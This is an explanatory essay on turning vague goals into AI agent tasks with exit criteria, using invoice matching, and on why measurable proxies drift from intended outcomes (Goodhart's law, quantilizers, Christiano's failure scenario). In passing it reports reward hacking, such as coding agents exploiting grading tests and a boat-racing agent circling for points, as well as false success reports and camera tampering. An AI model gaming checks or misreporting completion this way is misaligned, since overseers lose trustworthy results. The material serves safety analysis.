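# Giving AI agents tasks with exit criteria, and the difficulty of measuring open-ended goals

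## How a goal becomes a task that can end

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser and reacting to the results. People usually give agents goals in ordinary language, which tends to be vague about when a job is over. One remedy is to write the goal as a task with exit criteria, which are stated conditions that determine when the task is over and which of a few named states it has ended in. The method suits work whose result somebody can inspect, such as comparing an invoice with an order. It is much less suited to goals like running a business well or doing good research, because people do not agree on when such a goal is complete or what counts as success.

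Stopping is more of a problem for agents than it was for chatbots. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a move from systems that answer questions to systems that complete tasks. They define an agent as a closed loop that takes in observations, tracks the state of the work, decides, acts, and adjusts to feedback. A chatbot is done when its answer ends, but a loop has no stopping point of its own, so either the model or the software around it has to determine when the work is finished. Guo and colleagues call that software the harness and include verifying results among its six duties.

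### From a wish to a task

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to "keep our supplier payments in order". The intended outcome is whatever the manager wants to be true, written down or not. The right suppliers should receive the right amount at about the right time, and the company should not pay for goods that never arrived. The manager probably also wants many other things that they would only think to mention after something went wrong.

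The task is the narrower piece of work that the agent receives: "for each invoice, end in matched or escalated". Matched and escalated are end states, the named ways the task may end. A matched invoice agrees with the company's purchase order and delivery record. To escalate an invoice, the agent hands it to a person with the reason, which ends the agent's part of the task.

Each end state needs an exit criterion, the condition that must hold before the task counts as having ended there. For "matched", the criterion might be that supplier, quantities and price agree with a purchase order to within one per cent. The check is the procedure that decides whether the criterion holds. A database comparison is enough here, but other work needs a software test, a judging model or a person who reads the result. The agent's statement that it has finished is a completion claim, which the check confirms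 or refutes.

The distinctions matter because each part can fail while the others are sound. A comparison that covers prices but not quantities is a bad check of a good criterion. A criterion that doesn't cover duplicates will let the same delivery through twice, even if the check applies it correctly. And every invoice could be matched correctly while suppliers wait three months for their money, because the task didn't include paying them.

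An exit criterion has to state what should be true after the task, so that a check has something to test. A list of steps can't replace it, because an agent can follow every step in "Open the invoice, look up the order, compare the two" and still leave the invoice unsettled.

### Ends other than success

If "matched" were the only end state and an invoice arrived for which no purchase order exists, the agent could search forever or record a false match. A task that can end only in success therefore puts pressure on the agent to report success falsely. The remedy is to add end states that let the agent stop and report that it did not succeed.

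| End state | What has to be true | What the manager does next |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The invoice agrees with an order and a delivery record | Nothing, or a spot check |
| Escalated | A named person has the invoice and the agent's reason for passing it on | Decides the case |
| Impossible | No match can exist, for instance because the supplier has cancelled the invoice | Closes the item |
| Out of budget | The allowed time, money or number of steps has run out | Grants more, or takes over |

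"Out of budget" means that the agent ran out of resources, and the invoice may still have a matching order. "Impossible" is much harder to check than "matched". Anyone can check a match by looking up the order, but a claim of impossibility covers everything the agent failed to find, including in places where it did not look. A cautious manager might have a person confirm every "impossible" result.

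Researchers who built agents long before language models reached a similar arrangement. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) summarizes a theory of goal life cycles, in which a goal moves from pending to active, and then to suspended, aborted or successful. It also reports a proposal by Dennis and Fisher to attach explicit success, failure and abort conditions to every long-running action. Such actions are common in robots. Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, start from a framework where an agent adopts a goal at someone's request and stays committed unless that person cancels it. The invoice task should also allow cancellation, because the manager may want the agent to leave one supplier alone while the lawyers are talking.

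### Goals to achieve and goals to maintain

Agent researchers distinguish achievement goals, which an agent brings about once, from maintenance goals, which are conditions it has to preserve. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the examples of a self-driving car's destination, which the car can discard on arrival, and a thermostat's temperature range, which still applies after the room first reaches it. "Keep our supplier payments in order" is a maintenance goal, because payments that are in order on Tuesday must still be in order on Wednesday.

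The invoice task avoids this problem by splitting the maintenance goal into a series of achievement goals. Each new invoice starts a task that ends, while the series continues. But these tasks don't cover the whole maintenance goal. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals, where the agent restores a condition after a violation (a robot refuels once its tank falls below a threshold), from proactive ones, where it acts beforehand to avoid violations. The invoice task is reactive, because nothing happens until an invoice arrives. A good bookkeeper also notices when a regular supplier's bill has not come this month, but in that case there is no invoice to start a task.

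### The same idea in symbols

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, needed a minimal definition of a goal for a proof about what capable agents must have learned, and their definition fits exit criteria closely. A goal is a pair: a set **g** of goal states, and a temporal operator O that fixes when the agent has to reach one of them. They write it as

φ = O([(s, a) ∈ **g**])

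where s is the state of the environment and a is the agent's action. The operator is Now, Next (at the next step) or Eventually (at any future time, written ◇). Goals combine in sequence, so that one has to come before another, or in parallel with "or" (written ∨), so that either is enough. For a single invoice:

ψ = ◇[status = matched] ∨ ◇[status = escalated]

In words, the goal is that this invoice will at some point have the status "matched" or "escalated". Richens and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. They measure the robot by the probability that it does one or the other, relative to the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer may be the better choice.

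However, a repair and an alarm satisfy the formula equally well. If an engineer is always in the next room, a robot that fetches her every time scores perfectly without ever repairing a machine. Likewise, an agent that escalates every invoice always satisfies ψ. The task writer has to build in a preference for solving the problem some other way, for instance by allowing escalation only after the agent has searched the orders by supplier and by amount.

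Maintenance goals need one more operator, Always (□), which is shorthand for "not eventually not", so □p means that p is false at no future moment. Always and Eventually differ in what a record of past events can prove or disprove. One ledger entry proves that an invoice is eventually matched, but no length of fruitless searching disproves it, so an Eventually goal needs a budget if it is to end in failure. One late payment disproves "suppliers are always paid on time", but no run of good months proves it, so a maintenance goal can fail but cannot succeed unless its author adds a date ("until 31 December") on which somebody checks whether it has held. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff) uses longer formulae in the same kind of temporal logic for goals that fit neither pattern.

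### When an agent may give up

The question of when an agent should let go of a goal has a literature of its own, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as partial plans that a person is committed to carrying out. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned part of that account into logic, with the aim of stating exactly the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set it out in symbols for a condition φ. If Cφ is short for "the agent has chosen that φ should come true later" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ", the definition comes to this:

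persistent goal φ ≡ Cφ ∧ B¬φ ∧ [(Bφ ∨ B□¬φ) comes before ¬Cφ]

The agent has chosen φ for some later time and believes that φ is not true yet. In these logics, an agent believes whatever is true in every situation it counts as possible. The clause in square brackets states the commitment. Before the agent stops choosing φ, it must believe either that φ holds or that φ never will. These two conditions are earlier forms of "matched" and "impossible".

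That formula doesn't cover running out of budget, since an agent can run out of money while a match is still possible. Cohen and Levesque allowed for dropping a goal for other reasons, but *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that they did not analyse what those reasons might be. For a practical task, those reasons are a large share of what the author has to write down.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) compares three levels of commitment in agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while what it intends is still one of its goals. If an invoice has no purchase order, the blindly committed agent keeps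 searching for one, while the single-minded agent stops when it concludes that none exists. The open-minded agent can stop earlier if the manager withdraws the request and the agent gives up the goal.

Rao and Georgeff proved that, under their axioms, one of which rules out postponing an intention forever, a blindly committed agent will eventually *believe* that it has achieved what it intended. To prove that the agent actually achieves it, they had to add an axiom that whatever the agent believes is true, and they conceded that real agents often find this hard to live up to. When an agent claims to have finished a task, an external check can serve the purpose of that axiom by testing whether the ledger and the order agree, instead of relying on the agent's belief that the invoice matches.

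An agent can correctly believe that its goal has been met even if it didn't do the work. Creel and colleagues discuss an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh that, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, a persistent goal can come true without the agent having acted. Their own fix is to require that an agent not procrastinate forever. For example, if a colleague matches an invoice by hand, the check passes and the agent's record shows a success it had no part in.

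*Proactive AI* (2026), a paper on assistants that plan their future messages, still draws on Cohen and Levesque's old theory, in which an intention has to persist but stay open to revision.

### Soft goals and the definition of done

In software, requirements engineering is the work of establishing what a system is for before anyone builds it. It separates goals with a clear criterion of satisfaction, such as "The system stores every invoice", from soft goals, which a design can only meet well enough. "Suppliers find us easy to deal with" is a soft goal because one design can serve it better than another, but there is no definite point at which it becomes true. Requirements engineers say that a design "satisfices" such a goal, borrowing the economist Herbert Simon's verb for reaching an acceptable level and stopping there.

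Software teams also write a "definition of done", a checklist that a piece of work has to pass before it counts as finished. *Done Done* (Shore and Warden, 2021) illustrates the need for one with a programmer who says a feature is done when she has written the code but has neither tested it nor combined it with the rest of the product. The sample checklist has ten items. A machine can check some of them, such as whether the automated tests pass and the build script works, but somebody has to ask the team whether the code is tidy enough and the customers whether they agree the work is finished. The item on bugs can be met in two ways, by fixing a known bug or by scheduling it as separate work, which is similar to "matched or escalated". Some coding tools now take a completion condition as a command and keep an agent working until the condition holds.

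Shore and Warden are wary of putting soft qualities such as speed on the list, because teams may then optimise too early or struggle to finish anything. As a compromise, they suggest an item to check the response time and, if it exceeds 500 milliseconds, either improve it or plan the improvement as a separate job. The threshold makes a soft goal checkable, but it is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended outcome that users do not feel kept waiting. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

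### What makes an objective open-ended

An open-ended objective is a goal with no agreed point of completion or no agreed measure of success. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, which is psychology teaching material, contrasts a clearly defined end state, such as stepping onto Mars, with one that is never fully complete, such as eating healthily. An objective can be open-ended for several reasons, four of which can arise even in paying suppliers.

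Some goals, including any maintenance goal, have no end point. This is the most obvious obstacle to turning a goal into a task that can end, but it is often the easiest to handle, because a manager can divide the work by invoice or by month and check each piece.

Cutting does not help when people have not agreed on a measure. Suppose the manager wants "good terms with our suppliers". The treasurer wants to pay as late as the contracts allow to keep the cash, while the purchasing department wants to pay early for the discounts and goodwill. Even if a database computes the average days to payment without error, they will still disagree about whether an increase is good.

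Sometimes everyone agrees on how to measure a goal, but the results arrive late. For example, an agent matches an invoice to an order that a dishonest employee forged. Every check passes, and an audit finds the fraud a year later. The audit is a good check, but the agent had to stop long before it took place.

Some work can only be judged by experts. For example, whether a large bill for roof work is treated as a repair or an investment can change a company's reported profit, and someone without accounting training can't tell a wrong answer with a fluent justification from a right one. An accountant then has to check the answer, and where accountants disagree, there is no agreed measure. When results arrive late or only experts can judge quality, a standard of success may well exist, but the manager can't apply it when the agent claims to be finished.

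## Why a measurable condition can part from the intended outcome

If nobody can apply the real standard when an agent claims to be finished, the exit criterion has to use a proxy, and Goodhart's law becomes a concern. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

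### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's sentence does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G, which has a value in every possible state of the world, but can act only on a metric M. The regulator picks a threshold c and accepts the states where M is at least c. Many exit criteria have the same form, since they end a task when a measured quantity reaches a stated level. The important question is how G changes as c rises.

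*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, states with a high M tend to have both a high G and a positive error. A basketball team that recruits on height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly. If G and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, a state with an M of 2 has an expected G of 1, and the error accounts for the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric. The manager should expect G to be lower than a high M, but has no reason to lower the threshold, because in this model a higher M still means a higher expected G.

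*Extremal* failure occurs when selection moves into a range where M and G are related differently. People usually learn the relationship from ordinary cases, and it may change or disappear outside them. An invoice agent that takes three minutes per match may well do better work than one that takes ten, but one that takes two seconds has probably not opened the delivery record.

In *causal* failure, M and G move together for some reason, but the regulator raises M in a way that doesn't depend on that reason. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises them without improving anyone's learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models trained to predict how people would rate an answer, gives a subtler hypothetical example. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length would then produce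 longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with different goals who reacts to the metric. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In the invoice task, a supplier who learns that the agent accepts any price within one per cent of the order can add 0.9 per cent to every bill. The agent can also be the second party. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that its findings might not hold once models could do so. Coding agents have since learned to exploit the software tests that grade them.

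*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit for anyone writing an exit criterion, because the noise behind regressional failure only makes the result disappointing, whereas the other mechanisms can make further effort useless or harmful.

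*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formally distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If the gaps resemble rounding errors, the highest-scoring cases are mostly good ones. But a forged purchase order that matches its invoice to the penny scores perfectly and fails the goal entirely. If gaps that large are common enough, a search for the closest match will tend to find forgeries.

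### Paying for the part that can be measured

Employers had this problem with workers long before it arose in software. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its cases is the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, cheated by passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating.

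In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured task (2). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. As long as the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the worker's cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the corresponding amounts within each task. The denominator reduces the bonus for a worker who dislikes risk (r) and faces a noisy measure (σ²). The numerator shows how the unmeasured task affects the bonus. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus shrinks. It can even turn negative for a task the employer values, if the unmeasured task is valuable enough.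 A larger bonus makes sense when the tasks help each other, because C₁₂ is then negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the idea to home renovation, where a late finish is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are not. They assume that the job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured part, and that the builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, dividing them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed would then lead the builder to put all his effort into speed, so the best contract has no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This fits the observation that home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that these clauses may also be rare in home renovation because homeowners keep changing the plans,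 which would nullify the clause.

Research they cite on electronics firms offers better support. The difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm used independent representatives or employed its own salespeople, as their model would suggest.

The result applies only loosely to AI agents, because they earn no wage. Their closest equivalent to a bonus is the weight that training or instructions put on the measured condition. The fixed wage works in the model because teachers and builders do some unmeasured work without extra pay. Whether an AI agent will do the same depends on how its developers trained it, which the model doesn't cover. The advice on job design applies more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and give strong incentives only in the first. For supplier payments,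 an agent might match invoices while a person manages relations with suppliers.

### Why the missing terms stay missing

The manager can't solve the problem by writing down everything that matters, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses contract theory to explain why. Economists call an agreement complete if it fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. No real agreement comes close. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

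Some gaps in contracts are oversights, while others exist because drafting more terms would cost too much or because no court could verify the facts on which a term depends. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training, have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't foresee every case, engineering is expensive, and nobody knows how to turn some values into a signal that a system can learn from. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled a group of targets to collect points and never finished the race.

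Some contracts are incomplete on purpose. The parties may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or to let a judge fill the gap if a dispute arises. A manager who lets an agent escalate does much the same thing, leaving a term blank and naming the person who will fill it when the case comes up. This takes less work than predicting every odd invoice, provided the agent recognises that a case is odd.

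Recognising the intended outcome is the hard part. Human contracts can work despite many gaps because law and custom supply implied terms, and almost any buyer or seller knows that the parties didn't mean rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps in the same way. Language models are probably better at this than the game-playing systems of 2018 because they are trained on vast amounts of human writing. But an invoice for rotten peas will still pass a check that compares only quantity and price.

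### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 100 hours of working time a month for supplier payments. It spends x hours clearing invoices and y hours investigating suspicious ones. The company counts cleared invoices, so its reports reflect x and omit y. Let the value of the work to the company be

U = √x + √y, with x + y = 100

The square roots mean that the first hours on either activity are worth more than later ones.

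| Hours clearing invoices (x) | Hours investigating (y) | Value to the company (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.42 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The agent starts at x = 20. Moving one hour from investigating to clearing adds about 0.11 to U and subtracts about 0.06, so the company gains. The gain shrinks as x rises and reaches zero at x = 50. After that, each additional hour moved does more harm than the last, although the reports show steady improvement until x = 100.

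An exit criterion of x = 50 stops the agent at the best possible point. Any criterion above 80, such as x = 90, leaves the company worse off than before the agent began, even though the agent met the criterion and the check was accurate. To choose 50, somebody had to know that investigating matters and roughly how much, and the measure omits that information. A manager who has seen only the range from 20 to 50, where x and U rise together, has good reason to ask for a higher x, so extremal failure can occur without any noise or cheating.

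### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. The world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A robot optimises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are feasible, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

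They first show that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy has its minimum value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled. In the hours example, the agent ends at y = 0.

A floor may be quite tolerable, so this alone does not imply a disaster. Their main theorem gives the conditions for one. Take any level of utility u, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to u or lower if two things hold:

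- The set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

A guarantee of this kind also requires the compactness condition. Without it, the robot can push some proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Compactness holds, for example, when U and C are sums of separate terms, each attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the constraint, and the utility gained per unit of constraint shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

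The theorem also assumes that the robot increases the proxy as much as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four the designers include in the proxy.

The hours example doesn't meet the condition on floors. Nobody can investigate for fewer than zero hours, so U never drops below 10 and the damage is limited. A manager can't use the theorem to work out which real tasks have low floors. Skipping one fraud check may cost a company at most the value of the invoice, but damage to its legal standing can be much greater.

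Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute the proxy omits, so that gains in a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. They admit this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. It can also block all improvement. With all 100 hours in use, an agent that may not reduce y cannot raise x above 20.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of the constraint. Small steps are then guaranteed to help, provided that the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too fast between reviews. At x = 20, the company should reward clearing invoices, and after x = 50 it should switch to investigations. This has the same effect as an exit criterion of 50, but instead of calculating 50 in advance, the company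 only has to notice when another hour of investigating becomes worth more than another hour of clearing.

### Whether bounded tasks are safer

The theorem is about a robot that never stops, so an obvious defence is to give agents tasks that end. AI safety researchers use the term "task-directed agent" for a system that carries out orders of limited scope one at a time instead of pursuing a single large goal indefinitely. A related idea is the satisficer (named after Simon's verb "satisfice"), an agent that accepts any result above a threshold, whereas a maximiser always prefers a higher score.

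There is a good case for both. Manheim and Garrabrant note that how much Goodhart effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. An agent that stops at "good enough" applies less of that power and is more likely to stay in the range where people have seen the proxy work. An agent that has to match forty invoices has little use for unlimited money or influence. Each time a task ends, a person can look at the result and change the next task, as the interactive remedy requires.

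However, this protection depends on where the threshold is set, as the criterion of x = 90 shows. A manager can also undo it gradually. Suppose the target is 50 in the first quarter and rises by ten each quarter. The first increase lowers U by only 0.07, which is too small for anyone to notice. By the fifth quarter the company is at 90, and the manager has pushed x up as a maximising agent would, even though each task was bounded.

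The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an agent with the goal of making a fixed number of paperclips, say one million. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny probability that it has miscounted, because a rational agent is never entirely certain about a matter of fact. If the agent always takes the action that makes success most probable, it will count again, then build better counting equipment, then acquire resources to protect the equipment. It can continue indefinitely, even though the number of paperclips is fixed, because it can always become slightly surer that it has made them.

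The problem comes from maximising a probability, so any standard that ranks agents by their probability of reaching a goal, like the one Richens and colleagues use, favours the same behaviour. An external check removes much of the problem in practice. If the software around the agent compares the ledger with the order and then ends the run, the agent's remaining uncertainty has no further effect. Before that point, uncertainty can still lead the agent to prepare excessively to be sure of passing.

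One could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. This makes it a satisficer, but the rule does not determine which acceptable plan it picks. Bostrom pointed out that a maximiser's plan also meets the threshold, so the agent may choose that plan if it considers it first. In the hours example, "at least 50 hours on clearing invoices" accepts x = 50 and x = 100 equally.

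Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a formal version of this worry, in which a worst-case robot gains a tiny amount ε in a proxy attribute while reducing an omitted one by 1/ε. If that can happen, the person's safest policy is to switch the robot off immediately, because even a very short run could do enormous harm. They exclude this case by assuming the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only to gain something in the proxy. A task writer can approximate this assumption with a budget and limits on which accounts and systems the agent may access.

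These arguments are about idealised agents and are little evidence of how often existing agents behave this way. But they establish that a modest target does not limit how an agent reaches it, so the author of the task has to set that limit separately.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the means an agent uses by keeping it close to ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* defines her alternative, the quantilizer, using a base distribution of outputs that people consider normal or unlikely to lead to disaster, a ranking of outputs, and a fraction q. The quantilizer returns a random output from the top fraction q of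 the base distribution, so with q = 0.1 it picks at random from the best tenth.

Picking from the top tenth makes any particular output at most ten times as likely as it was before. So for any kind of harm that is never negative,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

If one in 10,000 ordinary plans ends in disaster, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's plans will. This limit holds even if the ranking is badly wrong and its author never thought of the disaster.

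In the hours example, suppose human bookkeepers spend from 10 to 60 hours clearing invoices, with every value equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks plans by x will pick a value between 55 and 60, where U is between 14.07 and 14.12. A maximiser with the same ranking will pick 100, where U is 10. An exit criterion can use the same idea by setting a range based on good human practice, such as 50 to 60 hours, instead of a minimum.

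The protection depends on the quality of the base distribution. If bookkeepers ranged evenly from 0 to 100 hours, the top tenth would start at 90 and the quantilizer would do worse than the starting point of 20. When harm depends on how several separate decisions combine, the bound on risk can also grow by a factor of 1/q with each decision. After six decisions at q = 0.1, it can reach a million times the ordinary risk.

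*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computing for a small advantage. In a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI also says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### When easily measured goals crowd out the rest

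AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a society can drift from its intended goals in the same way as a single task. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep what works, or build a model of Bob and search for actions that will sway him. These methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, but not the goal of helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether her victory would lead to the society he wants. To help him decide, people need to understand why an action would have good effects.

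Christiano gives several pairs of a measurable goal and an intended outcome, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or feeling less uncertain and knowing more about the world. The measurable goal is already easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies against anything that can be scored. Over time, this kind of optimisation would shape society more than human reasoning about what people want. For example, police forces might reduce complaints by suppressing them.

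People would notice such failures and repair the proxies, and Christiano expects this to work for a while. But eventually the system becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so the repairs also rely on trial and error, which again needs a measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Much depends on whether people can fix proxies as fast as they fail. Institutions have used crude measures for generations and have replaced some of the worst, which is some evidence that people can keep up, at least when change happens at the speed of human institutions. Christiano's argument is a chain of plausible steps, but he gives no data comparing the two rates.

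In the discussion under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that the halfway condition Christiano describes is unstable. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as Facebook maximising clicks. If they have already lost the power to reverse such problems, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period could look brief to an onlooker, and said he had focused on it because it is the last time when people could still act. He also wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

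Shulman also warned that an AI trained to bring about scenes that look good on video may learn to tamper with the camera. Christiano thought developers could avoid such blatant failures for a long time, because most ways of corrupting a sensor involve earlier signs that a weaker AI could recognise. Wei Dai, another commenter, did not dispute the mechanism but worried that one vivid story would lead readers to overlook the many other risks from AI.

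Crowding-out can also happen on a smaller scale, even if none of these forecasts comes true. Suppose a company gives its agents only work that has a clear exit criterion. That work becomes cheap and fast, and managers find more of it to hand over. A difficult conversation with an unhappy supplier still takes a person's time, and if the company cuts staff because agents now process the invoices, fewer people will have time for it.

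## Invoices and bank reconciliation: matched or escalated

Invoice matching suits an agent well because bookkeepers settled on a way to check it long before anyone wanted to automate it. The usual check, three-way matching, compares a purchase order, a goods receipt and an invoice. The order records what the company agreed to buy and at what price, the receipt records what arrived, and the invoice records what the supplier charged. Suppose the company orders 100 chairs at $50 each, 90 arrive, and the supplier bills $5,000 for all 100. Someone who compares only the order and the invoice will find that they match and overpay by $500, because only the receipt shows that ten chairs are missing.

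Much of the method's strength comes from having different people write the documents. The purchasing department writes the order, the warehouse writes the receipt and the supplier writes the invoice, so an inflated bill will match only if someone inside the company colludes or makes a mistake. An agent that can edit the receipt removes this protection, because it can make the documents agree by changing one. The agent should have read-only access to all three.

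Even a sound three-way match can miss errors that involve more than one invoice. The same bill may arrive by post and by email, and both copies will agree with the order. A supplier may also deliver in two parts and bill the full amount each time. The check therefore has to total everything the supplier has already billed against the order. *The Fabricator*, an Australian government guidance page on fraud, recommends processes that catch duplicate claims and workflows that let only the appropriate decision-maker approve a payment. Services such as legal advice are harder to check because no warehouse receives them. Someone who used the service has to confirm that it was provided, and a busy manager may do so without much thought.

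### Tolerances and bank balances

Requiring an exact match would stop many legitimate invoices over differences in rounding, freight or exchange rates. Companies therefore set a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. If a person's review costs $8, querying a $3 difference loses money even when the supplier is wrong.

A percentage alone makes a poor tolerance, because one per cent of a $200 order is $2 and one per cent of a $500,000 order is $5,000. The company can combine two limits, say one per cent or $50, whichever is smaller. Keeping a running total of each supplier's discrepancies helps catch one that always bills just inside the limit. The agent should record which version of the tolerance it applied, since an invoice approved under an outdated policy looks like any other match in the ledger.

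Bank reconciliation applies the same idea to cash. The company compares the balance in its ledger with the balance on the bank statement and explains the difference. If the ledger shows $50,000 and the bank shows $48,700, a $1,300 customer payment that the company has booked but the bank has not yet credited would explain the gap. But if the check tests only whether the unexplained difference is zero, the agent could pass by citing an unrelated $1,300 transaction. A better exit criterion also requires evidence for each item in the explanation. In this case, the payment should appear on the next bank statement.

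### What to hand over

An escalation saves work only if the reviewer can decide faster than by starting again. A reviewer who receives only "Invoice 4471 does not match" has to repeat the whole comparison. A more useful note would be: "Invoice 4471 bills 100 chairs, but the receipt of 2 May records 90. I found no later delivery up to 9 May. Should we pay for 90 now or wait for the other ten? The early-payment discount ends on Friday."

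This note gives the conflicting figures and their source documents, so the reviewer can verify them. It also describes how far the agent searched for a later delivery. From the question and deadline, the reviewer knows what to decide and by when. The agent has to send the note to someone with authority over the payment. A warehouse clerk can confirm whether ten chairs arrived late, but probably can't approve a partial payment.

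### When to escalate

The decision whether to escalate depends on two costs and a probability. Let p be the probability that the agent's proposed match is right, L the cost of a wrong match, and c the cost of a review, and assume for now that a review always finds the right answer. A match costs nothing when it is right and L when it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. An escalation always costs c. The agent should therefore hand over the invoice when

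(1 − p) · L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

If a wrong match costs $400 and a review costs $8, the threshold is 1 − 8/400, or 98 per cent. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 invoices each have a 99.5 per cent chance of being matched correctly, and the other 100 each have an 80 per cent chance.

| Policy | Match rate | Expected wrong matches | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match all 1,000 | 100% | 24.5 | $9,800 |
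| Escalate all 1,000 | 0% | 0 | $8,000 |
| Escalate the doubtful 100 | 90% | 4.5 | $2,600 |

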